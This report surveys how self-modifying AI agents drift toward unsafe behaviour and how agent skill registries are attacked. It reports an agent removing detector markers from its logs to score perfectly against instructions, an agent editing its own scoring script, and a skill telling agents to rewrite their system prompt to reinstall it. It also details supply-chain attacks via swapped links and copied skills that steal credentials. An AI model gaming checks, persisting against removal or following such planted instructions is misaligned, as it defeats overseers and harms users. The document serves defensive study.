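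One experiment on workflow used AFlow, a system that searches for the best arrangement of steps. It started with a single step that answered programming questions. After 20 rounds, the workflow consisted of three independent attempts followed by a step that picks one. The refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The picking step tended to choose the more detailed answer. In one case, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message pretending to.

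The new workflow gave the model three chances to comply with each request, which accounts for most of the fall in refusals. If the model refuses each attempt 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, it refuses all three only 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. Attempts at the same request are not fully independent, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that the model was about as likely to refuse any single attempt as before.

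### Why no attacker is needed

These agents became less safe while getting better at their work. The table shows results for three of them before and after they modified themselves, and the effect of a remedy that Shao and colleagues tried afterwards.

| Part that changed | Useful work, before and after | Safety measure | Before | After | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 46% to 60% of 50 software repairs | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
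| Model weights (Absolute Zero, 7B base model) | 64.8% to 74.4% on a mathematics test | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | 81.6% to 93.3% on a programming test | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The agent's own updates caused the harm here, whereas an attacker normally has to get something harmful into an agent. The updates kept whatever raised the score, and the score didn't include safety. One of the tool cases involves no malicious person. An agent writes a tool that removes names and phone numbers from customer records, then reuses it on medical records, where the ages and postcodes it leaves behind could still identify patients.

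The claim doesn't cover everything in the study. Someone has to plant the code in a poisoned software project, and a drop in refusals does harm only when someone makes a harmful request. So for an agent that takes requests only from a few trusted staff, the drop in refusals matters less than the lesson about refunds.

The table also separates two kinds of change that people often confuse. *Growth* is a change in what an agent can do, and *drift* is a change in how it tends to behave. A finding that an agent can't do something can go out of date through growth, and a finding that it refuses to do something can go out of date through drift. A test for one kind of change doesn't detect the other. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes this point in a heading, "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence". A company that monitored only the number of jobs completed would have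 seen all three agents in the table improve.

### Remedies, and results on newer models

The remedies in the table take little work to apply. For memory, Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself. For self-training, they trained the model further on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. For workflow, they added an instruction to the picking step to avoid harmful answers. Each of these helped, but none fully restored the agent's original safety. For fetched tools, a warning about unsafe projects worked better, raising one model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%. For tools the agent writes itself, they proposed scanning each new tool for flaws and having a model check it again before reuse, but didn't test this. They also proposed, without testing, keeping a log of every self-modification and a way to undo it.

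Human judges largely agreed with the AI judge that scored these experiments. For each model, they disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 memory cases. The experiments' main weaknesses are that they used small sets of cases and older models, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

The risk assessment *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. In the memory cases, their average rate of unsafe responses rose from 12.5% without a history to 66.4% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in the 40 cases, so the effect is not inevitable. GPT-5.2 responded unsafely in 25, including every sales and customer service case. GPT-5 did so in 14 in the 2025 study, but the two results may not be comparable. No model in that study responded unsafely without a history, whereas ten of the 11 newer models did so in 40% to 80%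 of the sales cases, so the cases or the judging had probably changed.

The newer models failed in 43% of cases on average with tools they had written themselves, compared with 65.5% for the older models. The newer models still accepted between 82% and 95% of the poisoned projects. A safety reminder cut this to about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but Seed-OSS-36B stayed at 89%. Reminders were also unreliable in the memory tests. One eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in the sales cases but had no effect in the customer service cases.

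*MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory that has gone wrong in this way, adds evidence that memory is the cause, because attack success dropped substantially when the researchers removed the accumulated memory. Some models newer than those of 2025 still have the problem, but its size depends heavily on the model, so a company can't assume that a newer model has fixed it or that every model has it.

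### Agents that rewrite their own code

A harness is a program, so an agent that can write code can also rewrite its own harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, introduced, does this repeatedly. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the newer system tests each change instead:

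1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

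Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models stayed the same in each run. Progress was slower when Zhang and colleagues discarded the archive or used the same agent to write every change. In SkillsBench, the skills that models wrote for themselves lowered their scores. The rewrites here probably helped because they had to pass tests, which the SkillsBench skills did not.

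The gain also carried over to models not used in the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the rewritten one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%.

This is evidence of growth. Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful behaviour in the agents, but the loop scored them only on coding, so drift could have gone unmeasured. One improvement, making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best, resembles the change that nearly eliminated refusals in AFlow.

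The best-known case of gaming comes from a separate, smaller experiment. The model sometimes pretended to use a tool by writing out an invented command and result. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this and scored each agent on three tasks. The harness added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool, so the detector treated markers in the model's own text as a sign of imitated tool use. One agent reached a perfect score by removing the markers from the log, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating.

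The agents couldn't see the detector's code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. But hiding it wasn't enough, because the detector depended on a log that the agents could edit. A test of a self-modifying agent is safest when the agent can't change anything the test relies on.

Other systems of this kind have reportedly made similar gains. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a coding agent called SICA went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench problems in 15 rounds. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools in the middle of a job. Testers can't examine the finished version of such an agent in advance, because it doesn't exist until the job is under way.

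In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to improve next, and the agent couldn't change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite that procedure too. The new agent's gains on Polyglot were comparable to the earlier system's, and it also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The improved procedure still helped when they moved it to a new subject, grading mathematics. They caution that this doesn't establish self-accelerating improvement.

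*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that the benchmark set-up for *Hyperagents* let the agent access the answers through the version history of its files. The *Hyperagents* developers confirmed the leak, although the models they used may never have exploited it. Such faults matter more in these experiments than in an ordinary benchmark, because a loop that keeps whatever scores well would also keep a habit of looking up the answers.

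One of these systems cheated less after rewriting itself. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let an agent that does AI research rewrite itself for eight days. The process accepted seven of 99 proposed changes, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The researchers then tested the agents on a kind of task that was not part of the run, making code for graphics processors faster. In 55% of 38 cases, the original agent produced code that did well on the speed test it could see but lost the benefit in real use. The final agent did so in 32% of cases, and the engineers' agent in 39%.

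The fall from 55% to 32% represents a difference of nine cases, and the lead over the engineers' agent is about three cases. Srikanth and colleagues also work for Weco AI, which makes the agent. Still, there is a plausible reason for the improvement. The loop accepted a change only if the change improved results on hidden data, and one change added a reminder to every coding prompt that hidden data would decide the score. The contrast with Shao and colleagues' experiments suggests that the direction of drift depends on what the feedback rewards.

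Another accepted change repaired a faulty scoring script, which had been crashing on every test case whenever one failed. The repair was sensible, but it means the final agent had altered part of its own evaluation. Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the improved agent was better at improving agents. The result was inconclusive, with three runs on each side and almost equal final grades.

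### Products whose agents save their own skills

Most of the systems so far are research prototypes, but ordinary users can also run agents that modify themselves. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, where it can run commands, edit files and use a browser. Users can message it through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the model for a class of agents that keep files, logs and reusable skills from one job to the next. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that OpenClaw agents save what they learn in six forms: the current context, new text files, logs, changes to Python code, changes to skills, and changes to the SOUL file, which holds the agent's core instructions. A review that covered only the skills would miss anything the agent had saved in the other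 five forms.

In the same assessment, researchers put OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. Some agents rewrote their SOUL files after reading other agents' posts, and those running on MiniMax-M2.1 did so most actively. Agents that started with strict security instructions mostly left the file alone. The researchers then gave one SOUL file rewritten by a MiniMax agent to agents running on four different models, and tried 30 prompt injection attacks on each. With this file, the number of successful attacks fell on every model, from 16 to 10 on the weakest and from 1 to 0 on the strongest.

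This is the clearest case of agents in a real product modifying themselves without measurable harm, but the result depends on one file and on what the agents happened to read. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 were about security awareness. An agent that spent two days reading about something else might have learned nothing that would help it resist attacks.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is about skills. In one example, a user asks an agent to write a script that sends local settings files, which may contain passwords, to a team address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, somebody asks for the standard scripts on a new copy of the project. The agent loads the skill and sends the new files to the same outside address, although the second request was harmless.

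To measure how often this happens, Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Nine tasks in each sequence are malicious, nine are related but harmless, and the last three are harmless tasks in a new session. Between tasks, they erased everything except the agent's skills, so any lasting change had to come from the skills. They tested OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, all running on MiniMax-M2.7. Hermes has a built-in background review that writes skills. The other skill-writing methods were research add-ons, so most of the results don't describe the products as people install them.

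Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and method. In 19, the agent loaded an unsafe skill in the new session, and in 15 it then did harm. Writing skills also changed how the agents handled the malicious tasks themselves. With its built-in review on, Hermes carried out the harmful part of 72.4% of them, compared with 43.6% when it couldn't save skills. In 15 of the 21 combinations, agents also completed more of the harmless work, so someone choosing a method by its usefulness could easily pick a dangerous one.

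These figures show that the failure can happen in many agents, but not how common it is in ordinary use. Mao and colleagues built the tasks from three patterns that had produced failures in earlier tests, and nine of the 21 tasks were malicious, far more than most offices would see. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5% of tasks. Yet in a separate test of two combinations, they found harm in 16.0% of tasks without any malicious tasks beforehand. These two results are hard to reconcile, so it is uncertain how often agents write unsafe skills from ordinary work.

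Mao and colleagues also tested a remedy on OpenClaw with two of the add-on methods. It checks each skill when the agent writes it, removes unsafe steps, and retires skills that later lead to harm. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A second version, which accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a few harmless tasks, kept harm at 5.3% and completion of harmless tasks at 52.0%. A third version judged skills only by how useful they were and ignored safety, but it still cut harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing bad skills of any kind, which a company could do without deciding which ones are dangerous.

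## What public skill collections show about change after publication

An office that never lets its agent write skills can still end up with skills that change, because it may install them from strangers who keep editing them. Public skill registries hold a partial record of these edits, as does GitHub, the code-hosting site where the files for most public skills are kept. Researchers can see from this record what changed in a skill and when, but not who was running the skill at the time or whether an edit altered what anyone's agent did.

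### The size of the registries

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, counted the skills on three registries on March 9, 2026. Zhou and colleagues gave rounded figures for five registries in May. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted the listings on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, on July 14.

| Registry | March 9 | May | July 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 18,412 | over 40,000 | 68,096 |
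| Skills.sh | 86,800 | over 90,000 | |
| SkillsDirectory | 36,109 | | |
| SkillHub | | over 80,000 | |
| SkillNet | | over 300,000 | |
| SkillsMP | | over 700,000 | |

A count of the skills in a public collection is of little use without a date, because collections can grow quickly. Xiong and Zhang report that ClawHub had 33,399 listings on March 20 and 65,175 on June 22. Authors had created 63% of the June listings in March and April. Growth then slowed from about 340 listings a day to about 130. SkillsMP probably grew even faster at first. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites two crawls of one registry, apparently SkillsMP, which found 15,082 listings in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later.

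The counts also measure different things. ClawHub stores the skills it lists, while SkillsDirectory and Skills.sh, which the company Vercel runs, link to skills kept in their authors' GitHub projects. Holzbauer and colleagues followed the links on Skills.sh and could retrieve only 55,366 of the 79,735 listed skills, but the same projects contained another 77,456 skill folders. The total for Skills.sh therefore depends on whether those folders are counted.

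Adding up the registries' totals would count many skills more than once. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 296,389 skills from three registries and GitHub. About one in five was a duplicate, and removing these left 238,180. They found duplicates by comparing fingerprints of the skills' contents, which match only when the copies are exact. A copy with one altered character still counts as a separate skill, so the number of distinct skills must be lower than 238,180.

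About 21,800 skills listed in the registries were no longer in the GitHub projects that were supposed to contain them, and 188 projects had become private or required a login. An author can move, rewrite or delete a skill while its listing stays the same.

### How often published skills change

The first large study of these edits appeared in November 2026. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, reconstructed the histories of 84,200 skills from 750,898 commits. (A commit is a saved set of changes to a project's files.) They chose the skills in three steps:

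1. They looked for GitHub projects that were active between September 1, 2025 and April 23, 2026, and kept those with more than three stars (a star is a user's bookmark) and more than three uploads of changes. This left 196,970 projects.
2. In these projects they found 296,051 files that looked like skills and had a name, a description and some content.
3. They kept skills with more than three commits, leaving out commits that only fixed typos or spacing, and removed duplicates. This left 84,200 skills in 7,776 projects.

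Of these skills, 58.5% changed fewer than five times after their creation, and 4% changed more than 20 times. In the most frequently changed group, 86.9% came with extra documents, scripts or material tied to a particular project. According to Huang and colleagues, these skills change often because they have to change whenever the project does. When a skill changed again, it did so within a week in 83.1% of cases and after more than a month in only 6.0%.

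These figures overstate how often a typical skill changes, because the third step kept only skills with at least four commits, one to create the skill and three to change it. "Fewer than five times" here therefore mostly means three or four. The filter excluded the many skills that never changed after they were created. Before it was applied, about 36% of the skills had no substantial change after the first commit. ClawHub numbers the versions of its skills, and *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that most of the software engineering skills sampled there never got a second version. One skill had reached 72 versions, but version counts can also overstate change, since some authors release a new version without changing anything of substance.

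The finding about weekly gaps also needs care, because skills that change often dominate the figure. A skill with 30 changes contributes 29 gaps, while one with three changes contributes two. The study also covered less than eight months, and the format was new, so few long gaps could appear. A skill revised once a year could look as if it never changed.

Even so, the study found tens of thousands of skills that changed at least three times within eight months. If someone tests an agent with one of these skills during a period of frequent updates and installs every update, the test results will describe an old version of the skill within days.

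### What people change, and why

Most skills contain no code. Huang and colleagues found scripts in 14.6% of the 84,200 skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found them in 12% to 16% of skills on GitHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, but in 44% of those on ClawHub. The rest consist mainly of written instructions and background knowledge, so a reviewer who checks only code will have nothing to check in most skills.

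Only 35.2% of the skills included steps for checking the agent's results, and 49.6% included instructions for handling failures. These omissions matter most once a skill is out of date. Suppose the plumber's redesigned website no longer shows a call-out price. A check in the skill might lead the letting agency's agent to stop and ask the office manager. Otherwise, the agent may book the plumber at any price unless the model detects the problem without being prompted.

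To find out what people edit, Huang and colleagues narrowed the study to 5,628 skills that each had more than ten commits and belonged to a project with more than 40 stars. A language model sorted the changes by the part of the skill they affected, the kind of edit and the probable reason. The largest share, 40.0%, affected the workflow, which covers the steps the agent should follow and how it should check results and handle failures. But edits to the checks made up only 4.7% of all changes, and edits to failure handling 7.1%. Authors mostly added detail or refined existing content. They made a skill shorter or simpler in 13.1% of changes and reorganised one in only 2.4%.

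About half of the changes (50.4%) improved a skill that already worked. The rest corrected faults, adapted the skill to changes elsewhere or tried to prevent future problems. The most common reason, given for 15.6% of changes, was to make a skill more complete. Another 9.4% were meant to help agents find the skill when they needed it. For example, one author added words about visualisation to a design skill's description so that agents would open the skill for visualisation requests.

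An edit like this can matter as much as new instructions. Liu and colleagues found that agents often leave installed skills unopened, so a better description could make an agent use a skill that had gone unused since the test. More generally, half of these edits aimed to expand what an agent can do. An author improving a skill has little reason to think about somebody else's safety test.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Huang and colleagues checked the model's labels by hand on 404 commits from just 27 skills. The model's labels matched the human ones 82% of the time for the kind of edit and 84% for the reason. With that much disagreement, a difference of a point or two between reasons is too small to interpret, but the large share of improvements is probably real. The sample also includes only popular, active skills, whose authors may have different reasons for editing than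 someone who maintains a skill for five colleagues.

### What scanners found after security fixes

Huang and colleagues tested whether edits meant to make a skill safer had a measurable effect. The model had labelled 1,156 commits as security improvements, and the researchers kept 876 after checking them by hand. They then ran two scanners, programs that search a skill for signs of danger, on the versions before and after each commit. The table shows whether the number of high or critical findings changed.

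| Scanner | Fewer findings | No change | More findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 133 (15.2%) | 633 (72.3%) | 110 (12.5%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 95 (10.8%) | 717 (81.8%) | 64 (7.3%) |

With Cisco's scanner, falls outnumber rises, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between what developers intend and what they achieve.

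The scanners may explain part of the gap. If a scanner reported no serious findings before a fix, its count of them couldn't fall, however good the fix was. Scanners also raise false alarms that no sensible edit would remove. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills in which a scan produced 34 critical findings. Of these, 28 came from three rules that flag skills that read a setting from the computer and also contact the network. Any skill that logs in to its own service with its own access key does both.

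Xiong and Zhang compared human judgement with the results of the three scanners shown on ClawHub. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had scanned. Two annotators with software security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They decided that 69 of the skills warranted closer review. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimate that the worst scanner caught 22% of such skills and the best 61%. They could use only skills whose files still matched an archive from March, so the scanners may do better or worse on skills that change often.

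A scan result that stays the same after a security fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix failed, and a scan that finds no problems is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Running an agent on the same tasks with the old and new versions of a skill would be more informative, and the tests designed for single skills do this. Huang and colleagues recommend such regression tests for skills.

### How common bad skills are

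Published figures for bad skills differ by a factor of up to about 160. Badhe, Chung and Tiwari write in *Agent Skill Security* (2026) that up to a quarter of published skills have security-critical defects. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about one in 630.

Both can be right, because a defective skill is usually not malicious, meaning built to do harm. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working passwords and access keys that authors had left in their skills. That is a serious flaw, but it mainly harms the careless author.

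The figure of one quarter probably comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which audited 31,132 skills from December 2025. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), 26.1% of those skills had at least one of 14 kinds of vulnerability, and skills with scripts were about twice as likely to have one as skills without. The table lists this figure with the count of malicious skills and several other figures that Holzbauer and colleagues collected.

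| What the figure counts | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that ClawHub's scanners flagged | ClawHub, early 2026 | 46.8% |
| Skills that the scanners on Skills.sh flagged | Skills.sh, early 2026 | 23.0% |
| Skills that SkillsDirectory's scanner flagged | SkillsDirectory, early 2026 | 6.0% |
| Skills with at least one vulnerability | 31,132 from two registries | 26.1% |
| Skills with a critical flaw | 3,984 from ClawHub and Skills.sh | 13.4% |
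| Skills with a critical flaw | 40,285 from Skills.sh | 9% |
| Skills confirmed as malicious | 98,380 | 0.16% |

Most of these figures are counts of alerts or flaws, and only the last is a count of confirmed malice. Holzbauer and colleagues tried to find out how many alerts indicated something worse than a flaw. They took 2,887 cases in which a scanner had flagged a skill from a GitHub project, and compared each skill with the project's documentation and code. A skill that uploads files, for example, might look alarming by itself but ordinary in the project of a file-storage company. After this comparison, only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

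That 0.52% is a share of the flagged cases, not of all skills, and it is fairly close to what the other figures imply. If 26.1% of the 98,380 skills had a vulnerability, that would be about 25,700 skills, and the 157 malicious ones would make up 0.6% of them. The researchers used different collections and definitions, so the match may be luck, but it suggests that well under 1% of the skills that scanners flag are malicious.

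Both low figures probably miss some malicious skills. Watching what a skill does can only confirm harm that happens during the check. Comparing a skill with its project doesn't help much if the attacker has copied a respectable project in full, as happened in July 2026.

The share also depends on the date. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace, more than seven times the 157 in the larger study. According to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, the security company Bitdefender reported in the same month that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed were malicious. This is a vendor's own figure from the platform's first weeks, so it shouldn't be applied to ClawHub today. *Agent Skills in the Wild* warns that its rates are likely to be unstable too, since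 they could fall as registries improve their checks or rise as more attackers take an interest.

Someone who installs a skill at random is unlikely to get a malicious one but has a fair chance of getting a badly made one. These odds apply to skills as they were on the day of the audit.

### Skills that changed after approval

When a program checks something and uses it later, the thing may change in between. Programmers call this weakness "time of check to time of use". Skills have it because approval lasts. Li, Wu and their co-authors explain that a user who approves a skill once may give it lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections. Badhe and colleagues point out that a new version also benefits from users' trust in earlier versions.

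Other users are unlikely to notice a bad change for you. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. Among the skills they could read, 85% had text suggesting sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using the network. Their detector counted any web address as a sign of network use, so many of these skills are probably harmless, but few show any sign that a user has looked at them.

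#### AIR's demonstration, June 2026

The security firm AIR built a skill to show how little a review at the time of publication guarantees. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to use Stitch, a Google design tool, to make a web page for a business. Nothing in its folder was harmful. The skill sent the agent to a website for help installing Stitch, which is normal for a new tool, but the website belonged to AIR.

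AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. According to The Hacker News (2026), scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that Skills.sh uses, all marked the skill as safe. They examined only the skill's folder. The website then led to the genuine Stitch documentation, so a person who followed the link would have found nothing wrong with the instructions either.

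Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the web page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. Both details come from AIR, which was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills and so had a commercial reason to make the danger look large. The method would still work if the true number were much smaller. Three weeks earlier, another security company, Trail of Bits, had got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on Skills.sh.

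In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, the developer Hoppe (2026) writes that the skill was still in the GitHub collection on September 23, three months after AIR published its report. He read the file and found no malicious line. The only clue was the web address, which a reviewer could have caught only by knowing where Google really hosts Stitch. Locking the skill to the approved version would not have protected anyone, because the version never changed.

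The content behind a link can also change without an attack on the skill. Skill authors often put made-up web addresses in their examples, and someone else may later register them. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that the company Manifold Security found such addresses in 349 skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub projects that a stranger could have taken over. Registries still listed 121 skills from these projects, including one with more than 1,000 installations.

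Nobody has a reliable count of the skills that depend on outside pages. AIR estimates that more than 17,800 public add-ons for AI agents drew instructions from unverified outside sources, according to SiliconANGLE. Most of those sources may be fine, but a user who approves such an add-on is also trusting whoever controls its sources later.

#### The copied skills that Zenity found, July and August 2026

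AIR's skill was a demonstration. A month later an attacker did something similar with skills that copied those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, except that this time the skill folders themselves changed. The dates are from Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report by the research group of a company that sells security for agents:

- **July 2:** The attacker copied Paperclip's entire GitHub project under a very similar name.
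- **July 5:** Skills.sh showed the first installations. The skills were still exact copies of the genuine ones.
- **July 6:** The attacker added malicious code to the surrounding project but left the skills alone.
- **July 11:** The attacker added harmful instructions to a setup document that came with the skills. On the same day, they were eighth on the registry's list of trending skills.
- **August 1:** Zenity's researchers noticed the skills while analysing a large batch.
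- **August 2:** Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and the projects, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

Agents that followed the new instructions ran a program that collected passwords and access keys from the user's computer and sent them to the attacker. The main file of each skill still described legitimate tasks. Progressive disclosure helped to hide the attack, because the harmful text was in a document that an agent would open only if it had to install or start Paperclip. A tester who tried the skills on everyday tasks with Paperclip already running might never have triggered it.

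Anyone who reviewed the skill files between July 5 and July 10 would have correctly found them clean. Users who kept those files kept clean instructions, but those who installed or updated the skills after July 11 got harmful instructions under the same names, with the popularity the clean versions had gained. Pinning the skills to the reviewed version would have helped in this case, unlike in AIR's.

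By early August, the counters on Skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations for the whole family of skills. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a number of people, because the total includes repeat installations and combines several skills that refer to one another. The number of victims is unknown. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity's remedy also promotes its own product, a tool that runs a skill in a sealed environment to see what it does.

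The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Outside researchers and an automated inspection service caught the first in under two hours, and a researcher caught the second within an hour, but the skills stayed up for 22 days after they became harmful. One difference is that the packages were harmful from their first upload, so a check on new uploads could catch them. The copies of the skills would have passed a check on new skills on July 5, and only another check after July 11 could have found the change.

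Vercel and GitHub acted quickly once they knew, but they could only remove what was on their own sites. Copies of the instructions may remain in other projects and on users' computers, where people have to delete them by hand. Deletion may not always be enough, because another malicious skill in Zenity's research contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it.

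In a later campaign, copies of harmful skills also outlived the account that first published them. Since July 2026, an attacker has published "improved" versions of popular coding skills that install a password stealer on Windows. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the original account is gone, but that on November 26 AIR counted 487 public GitHub projects still carrying the harmful files, 413 of them forks. One of the skills was still on Skills.sh, which Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* also reports. It had passed all three of the registry's security scans.

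## Testing skills one at a time, and in combination

Security scanners miss some harmful skills and often fail to detect fixes, so someone deciding whether to install a skill can learn more by running it first. An *admission check* consists of the tests and reviews a skill must pass before an agent may load it. Several teams built such checks in 2026, most of which assess one skill at a time.

### SkillTester

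Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills*, present SkillTester, which applies the paired method to tasks written for one particular skill:

1. The task author compares what SKILL.md promises with what the skill's files actually do, then writes ordinary tasks and awkward ones, such as a request that the skill ought to refuse.
2. The agent attempts each task once with the skill and once without. Running out of time counts as a failure.
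3. SkillTester checks whether the agent really used the skill. If it didn't, the task scores 0, however good the result.
4. If the agent used the skill and failed, the task also scores 0. If it succeeded only with the skill, the task scores 100.

When both runs succeed, the score depends on cost. SkillTester computes the following for tokens and again for time, and averages the two:

e = 50 − 25 × log₂(cost with the skill / cost without it)

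SkillTester gives 50 to a skill that doesn't change token use or time, and 75 to one that halves both. A skill that doubles both would get 25, but SkillTester raises this to 35 because it gives every success at least 20 points.

The scale cannot show that a skill made the agent perform worse, even though SkillsBench found tasks on which skills lowered the pass rate. If the agent completes a task without the skill and fails with it, the score is 0, the same as if it had failed both times.

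SkillTester tests safety with separate probes in three groups: unsafe actions, overstepping permissions, and leaking sensitive data. Each group's score is the percentage of probes passed, and the security score is the average of the three. A score of 100 is labeled "Pass", 80 or more "Caution", and anything lower "Risky". Averaging can hide a serious fault. For example, a skill that passed every probe in the first two groups but leaked data in six of ten probes in the third would score (100 + 100 + 40) / 3 = 80 and be labeled "Caution" rather than "Risky".

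Wang, Wang and Xu call their thresholds a starting point. They report no results for real skills, and the scores in their sample report are hypothetical, so there is no evidence yet of how often the labels are right.

### SkillAudit

*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) introduces a similar tool, SkillAudit, and does report results. A language model reads the skill and writes three scenarios that call for something the skill offers and the agent probably lacks. The agent sees only the goal of each scenario, and the grader keeps the checklist. The agent then works through every scenario with and without the skill in a sandbox, a sealed environment that logs what it does. A model grades both results:

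gain = (items passed with the skill − items passed without it) / items on the checklist

If the agent passes nine of ten items with the skill and seven without, the gain is 0.2. Unlike SkillTester's score, this score can be negative. SkillAudit also reports the time and tokens saved, using only scenarios in which both runs passed at least one item.

SkillAudit's safety check has two stages. First, a model searches the whole folder for 21 risk patterns, such as hidden instructions or access to passwords. Then, for each pattern found, SkillAudit builds a task in which the agent could do the risky thing and checks whether it does. The score starts at 100. Each finding subtracts 15, 10 or 5 points, depending on severity, multiplied by the confidence that the flaw exists and the confidence that the agent will act on it. The labels and thresholds are the same as SkillTester's. One severe flaw with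 full confidence on both counts leaves a score of 85 and the label "Caution", so a skill needs at least two findings to be labelled "Risky".

The paper covers 226 highly ranked public skills from 23 occupations. On tasks designed to show what the skills add, agents using GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 94.6% of checklist items with the skills and 76.3% without. With the skills, they took an average of 13% more time and used 24% more input tokens. The skills' safety was almost unrelated to their usefulness. On safety, 128 skills scored 100, 81 were rated "Caution" and 17 (7.5%) were rated "Risky".

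SkillAudit skips the second stage when the search finds nothing, so a score of 100 means only that the search found nothing. In a trial on 29 skills, the search found 91% of the 186 flaws that people had planted. Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones or ones an attacker has carefully hidden.

SkillAudit keeps the commands, output files, file changes, network log, costs and verdict for every run. A user who doubts a score can look up what happened, and a tester can repeat the same tasks after an update. SkillTester publishes just two scores and a label, which are quicker to read but harder to check.

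### Deciding what enters a library

SkillTester and SkillAudit inform a person, who then decides. In a system that adds skills automatically, the admission rules have to make that decision.

For *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.68 million skills from GitHub, discarded malformed ones, and kept only the earliest of any identical copies. An agent then read each remaining skill's folder and recorded what the skill needs to run, including credentials and network access; whether its instructions are consistent and complete; and whether a program could test it objectively. SkillsVote can also generate and run tasks for the testable skills. None of these steps checks for malicious instructions.

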